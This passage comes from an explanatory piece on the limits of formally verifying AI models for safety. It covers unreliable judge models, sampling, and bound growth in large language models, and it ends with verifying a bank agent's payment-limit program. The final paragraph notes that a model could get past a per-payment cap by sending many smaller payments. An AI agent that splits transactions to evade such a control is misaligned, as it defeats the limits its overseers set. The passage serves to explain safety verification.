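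The requirement is just as hard to write down. "The network must not advise that there is no conflict" can be written as an inequality between outputs, but no such formula exists for "the answer must not help someone build a weapon". Developers could instead try to prove that a judge model never gives an answer a high harm score, but this proof would have the same weakness as the power-grid proofs, because the judge may label a harmful answer harmless.

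Even with a perfect judge, the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer is usually false. A model that samples its tokens normally gives every token a probability above zero, so it could produce any harmful text. Developers could exclude unlikely tokens or try to prove that the probability of a harmful answer stays below some limit for every prompt in the set. That proof would have to cover every answer the model might give to each prompt.

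These problems are worse for large language models, which have billions of weights and use each token they produce as input for the next, so loose bounds on one step make later bounds even looser. Sinha and colleagues note that verifiers also need access to the model's internals and a formal description of the whole system. For an agent with tools, that description would have to include the websites and programs it uses.

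Some current work covers parts of the gap. The 2026 competition includes a set of problems on text classifiers, whose behaviour is easier to specify than a chatbot's because they choose from a fixed list of answers. One competitor, NNV, has a method that scales better to large networks and input sets but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The proven lower bound on harmful answers described earlier applies to a real language model, but it covers only one prompt at a time and can't show that the model is safe.

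Developers can also formally verify the ordinary software around a model. Suppose a bank's agent can send money only through a short program that rejects any payment above €1,000. The input set is every possible payment request, the requirement is one inequality, and the program is small enough to verify. The proof holds whatever the language model writes. However, the model could still send 20 payments of €900 unless the requirement also limits the total.
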